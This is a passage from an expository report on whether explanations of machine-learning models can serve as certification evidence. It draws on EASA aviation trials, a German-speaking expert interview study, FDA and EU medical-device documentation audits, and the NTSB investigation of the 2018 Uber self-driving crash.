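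The evidence for robustness concerns a 78-year-old woman on a ventilator. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where any score above 0.5 means that she should stay on the ventilator. A counterfactual tool produced three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction. Two changed five features and the other changed nine, and Jia and colleagues concluded that at least five features had to change to reverse the prediction.

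Three examples cannot establish the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, because the tool may have missed a smaller one. All three examples lower the same pressure setting, add a completed breathing trial and change the ventilator mode. An engineer could test for a smaller change by making only those three changes and running the network again. If the prediction reversed, the network would be less robust than the safety case suggests. Jia and colleagues do mark the claim as unfinished, because it covers only one patient.

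They consider explanations useful because clinicians can use them to judge a model that they could not otherwise examine. They also consider explanations insufficient, because researchers lack agreed ways to evaluate explanation methods and because an explanation describes what a model does without showing that it should do so. In their view, explanations also have no role in showing that engineers built the software correctly, which requires established methods such as code analysis and test coverage. A model like this would often need clinical trials too.

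The team did not develop the claims about data and software construction, and says its evidence does not justify using the model on patients. The case therefore shows where explanations can fit in an argument, but not whether an assessor would accept them.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes something similar for Britain's National Health Service. The proposal is to add evidence from explanations to existing documents, such as the hazard log and the clinical safety case, and to monitor whether the explanations stay stable after deployment. Jia and colleagues likewise say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published methods, lists explainability as one of several sources of evidence, alongside runtime monitoring, human review, formal verification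 and recertification.

### Trials of the aviation guidance

EASA has tested its ideas through innovation partnership contracts, under which the agency and a company study a system together. The projects covered two camera systems from Daedalean, Boeing's system for automated taxiing and a troubleshooting assistant from Lufthansa. EASA presents these projects as research or as illustrations of its guidance, so they do not show that an authority would accept an explanation as evidence towards an approval (certification credit).

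Daedalean's landing system uses a neural network to find the corners of a runway in a camera image, then calculates the aircraft's position from them. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA applies its objectives to this system, with different information for each audience. Engineers get heat maps that could reveal whether the network relies on markings peculiar to one runway or on objects beside it. Investigators get recorded inputs and outputs, and the pilot gets an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked.

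The pilot's picture is a good explanation because a pilot can see at once whether the corners are in the right place. If they are, the guidance calculated from them should be accurate. The picture does not show why the network put the corners there, but the pilot does not need to know. A diversion assistant has no equivalent, since pilots cannot tell whether a ranking is correct by looking at it.

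The example also shows how EASA might apply EXP-17, the objective that explanations be valid, for which it has suggested no means of compliance. For the landing system, EASA's answer is a component that estimates the uncertainty of the output. This estimate indicates how far the output may be wrong, not whether the explanation is true, sufficient or faithful, the three readings of "valid" discussed earlier. It may be adequate here because the picture displays the network's own output. But a company that copied this answer for a diversion assistant could offer a confidence level as proof that the assistant's stated reasons were valid.

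EASA's example allows a system with limited storage to record only its outputs, or only situations where it is very uncertain or its output conflicts with other sensors. Either option could hinder a later investigation. Investigators who had only the outputs could not rerun the network on what the camera saw. The second option might record nothing if the network were confidently wrong and the other sensors shared its error.

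EASA considers that the landing system can fully cover all the objectives for explainability and learning assurance without an extra layer of protection. This judgement concerns an example, and the supporting flight tests used uncertified hardware.

### The traffic cone and the missing aircraft

Daedalean's other system uses a neural network to spot nearby aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues report that it once identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular, cone-like part. They suggest explanation methods could have helped engineers understand why the network consistently made this mistake. To check whether the triangular part was the cause, the engineers could cover it in images of real helicopters and see if the network's confidence falls.

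Cima and colleagues warn that using such methods blindly can create false confidence. They suggest that a heat map should pass randomisation tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues before anyone relies on it, and that it should be computed without the correct answer. They also want the map to be strongest around the aircraft and weakest elsewhere, but a faithful map of a network that detects aircraft by the clouds around them would fail this requirement.

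Most explanation methods analyse something that a network has detected, but the more dangerous error for this system is to miss an aircraft on a collision course. The pilot can check a detection by looking at an enlarged picture of the other aircraft, but no such picture is available when the network misses one. Cima and colleagues suggest showing engineers where the network's confidence came closest to the detection threshold, or similar images in which it also found nothing.

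Their hazard assessment reflects this difference. If the system stops detecting traffic without warning the crew while another aircraft poses a threat, the failure is hazardous, the second most severe category. In an aircraft that flies itself, the same failure is catastrophic. Losing the video that lets pilots confirm a detection, or showing the wrong part of the image, is only a minor failure, because the assessment treats the video as optional for avoiding a collision. The safety argument therefore depends very little on the display that serves as the pilot's explanation.

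The assessment also assumes that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would without the system. The experiments on reliance give some reason to doubt this, and better pictures of the aircraft the system finds would not necessarily help pilots notice the ones it misses.

Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance is an explanation of the whole system, because it shows why experts should expect the network to perform well. They consider it stronger than the general explanations available for complex human decisions. They use "explanation" broadly, since an engineer could not use learning assurance to find out why the network mistook a cone for a helicopter. Their report also states that it creates no expectation of future certification.

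### Taxiing and troubleshooting

Boeing's experimental system listens to instructions from ground control, repeats them back, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it while avoiding obstacles. The crew confirms the route before the aircraft moves and can take over at any time. According to EASA's concept paper, the system should give the pilots real-time information about its intentions, goals and constraints, and the pilots can ask it for explanations. Maintenance staff get a more detailed log for use afterwards.

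These explanations mostly concern the plan. If the system overlooked a baggage cart, its explanation of the route could be accurate even as the aircraft headed towards the cart. Pilots would have to spot the cart through the windows, as they do today. The system also reads back ground control's instructions without waiting for the crew's approval. An explanation could help the crew correct a misheard instruction, but only after the controller has received the reply.

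Boeing says one aim of the project is to test the future requirements for machine learning on board aircraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the company has demonstrated the taxi system on a Cessna Caravan. Boeing presented the work at EASA's AI conference in August 2025, where the agenda described it as an "investigation" (EASA, 2025).

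The agenda used the same word for Lufthansa's project, a troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model. EASA's accounts of the conference do not describe what the assistant explains or to whom. An engineer repairing an aircraft would probably benefit most from links to the relevant pages of the maintenance manual, and could use them to check the advice directly. The engineer might still accept a wrong diagnosis if it cited a real and relevant page, much as the dermatologists did when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

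Lufthansa Industry Solutions has also had an AI maintenance assistant assessed by the testing company TÜV SÜD and the firm Calvin Risk, according to Computer&Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?* It is unclear whether this is the same assistant. The assessment covered compliance with the EU AI Act, so even a good result would not be an aviation approval.

Outside aviation, the European research project SAFEXPLAIN, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, worked from 2022 to 2025 to make deep learning explainable and suitable for safety certification. It studied trains that detect obstacles on the track, cars that respond to pedestrians and spacecraft that dock with a target. The explanations were mainly for developers and safety assessors. The designs also included monitors that supervised the networks in operation. Because the demonstrators were prototypes, the project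 could show that such designs are feasible, but not that an authority would approve a product using them.

### What 15 experts expected

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts who work on certification and explainable AI about whether explanation methods would help. The interviews took place between January and March 2024, and all the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Thirteen had at least extended knowledge of certification, and five were researching AI or explanation methods. Only one had the highest rating in both fields.

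All 15 participants considered explainability important for developing safe AI, which is unsurprising given their work. They said explanation methods had helped them find errors and biases, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand their data. They were less positive about explanations for users, who often could not understand them or had no time to read them. Some methods also gave different results when the analysis was repeated.

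The interviewees often chose explanation methods for convenience. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability. Fresz and colleagues describe such a method as a second black box, because users who cannot judge the model usually cannot judge the explanation method either.

The experts disagreed about the role of explanation methods in certification. Some expected the methods to have little influence, either because performance thresholds would matter more or because the methods could never be reliable enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all agreed that explainability is not truly measurable, or at least that measuring it would require user studies. They still wanted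 clear requirements, preferably specific metrics, so that companies would know how to comply.

Two interviewees said that, in their experience, certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. An honest company can unknowingly submit a heat map that misrepresents its network. To prevent this, either the company would have to guarantee that the map is correct, which is hard with current methods, or the assessor would need enough expertise to examine how the company produced it. This is a strong argument for requiring a faithfulness test with every explanation offered as evidence.

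Another interviewee pointed out that ordinary software testing relies on two assumptions. One is that testing one case also covers similar cases, so that one runway slightly too short can stand for all such runways. The other is that competent programmers do not make completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, which might reject one short runway and accept another that differs only in its surroundings. Explanations could suggest which cases the network treats alike, but only further tests could confirm this.

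One participant with a background in neuroscience doubted that real explanations are possible. This person thought that methods can provide only justifications, and that the only true explanation is the complete calculation from input to output. That view goes too far, because proofs like VeriX's are true of a network even though they leave out most of its calculation.

Another expert suggested that certifiers may have to judge AI by its overall consequences, and approve a self-driving car if they expect it to reduce deaths and injuries. This would make explanations less important, but it would require reliable data on rare accidents. Even if total deaths and injuries fell, the car could pose a new danger to one group, such as cyclists, and an explanation might have helped engineers find that danger before the car went on sale.

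Two interviewees doubted that technical standards bodies should decide how much explanation is enough, which they saw as partly a question for society. Some standards already cover the subject. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, on the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and that companies can use this analysis as a pass-or-fail criterion.

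The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, so the balance of opinion could be different among certifiers elsewhere. The interviews recorded what people expected, and nobody in the study assessed the same product with and without explanations. An experiment could give two groups of assessors identical files for a network with a hidden fault, add heat maps to one group's files, and count how many assessors in each group found the fault.

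EASA (2025), a newer survey of a broader group, asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses, and a strong majority wanted robust supervision by the authorities. Their main concerns included accountability and the limits of AI's performance. These answers do not show what evidence an assessor would find convincing.

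### What approved medical devices disclose

Medical devices offer evidence from actual approvals, because the FDA publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it authorises. In a 2025 review in npj Digital Medicine, researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 characteristics of the model and its evaluation. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

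In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, John Lin and colleagues found similar gaps when they examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. The summaries omitted the study design for 46.7 per cent of the devices, the size of the training sample for 53.3 per cent, and demographic information for 95.5 per cent. The two reviews cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

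Products approved for sale in the EU did little better in a smaller audit. In 2024, Jana Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 such radiology products. Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent of the possible total, with a median of 29.1 per cent.

Hospitals often cannot tell from these documents whether a device suits their patients. But the audits examined only public information, and a company may have given the regulator much more in confidence, so a low score does not show that the regulator approved a device without adequate evidence. Most of the American devices also predate the FDA's 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, so the audits provide little evidence about whether its advice on labelling will work.

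The audits also measure transparency rather than explainability, so a device could score highly even if its heat maps were unfaithful. To check faithfulness, auditors would need to look for the validation tests that the FDA now recommends for explanation tools, and would probably need access to the devices themselves.

### Recorded data after a fatal crash

In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what its software had done, without any explanation generated by the system.

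The data showed that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between treating her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise in time that she was crossing in front of the car. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to wait one second before reacting in such situations, to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

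The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. A video of the operator and records from a streaming service supported this finding. The Board also criticised Uber's safety management. An explanation of the car's decisions could not have established these parts of the cause, because they concerned the operator and the company.

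The investigators learned a lot about the software because it had recorded its intermediate results, including each classification and predicted path, and because engineers could explain the programmed rules that used them. A record of the final commands alone would have shown only that the car did not brake in time. The investigators could not tell from the data why the software first classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. They could still identify serious design faults, such as the software's failure to keep her earlier positions, which would have given it a better chance of predicting her path.

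A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking might not produce intermediate classifications for investigators to read. They would then have to rerun it with altered images, for example with the bicycle removed.
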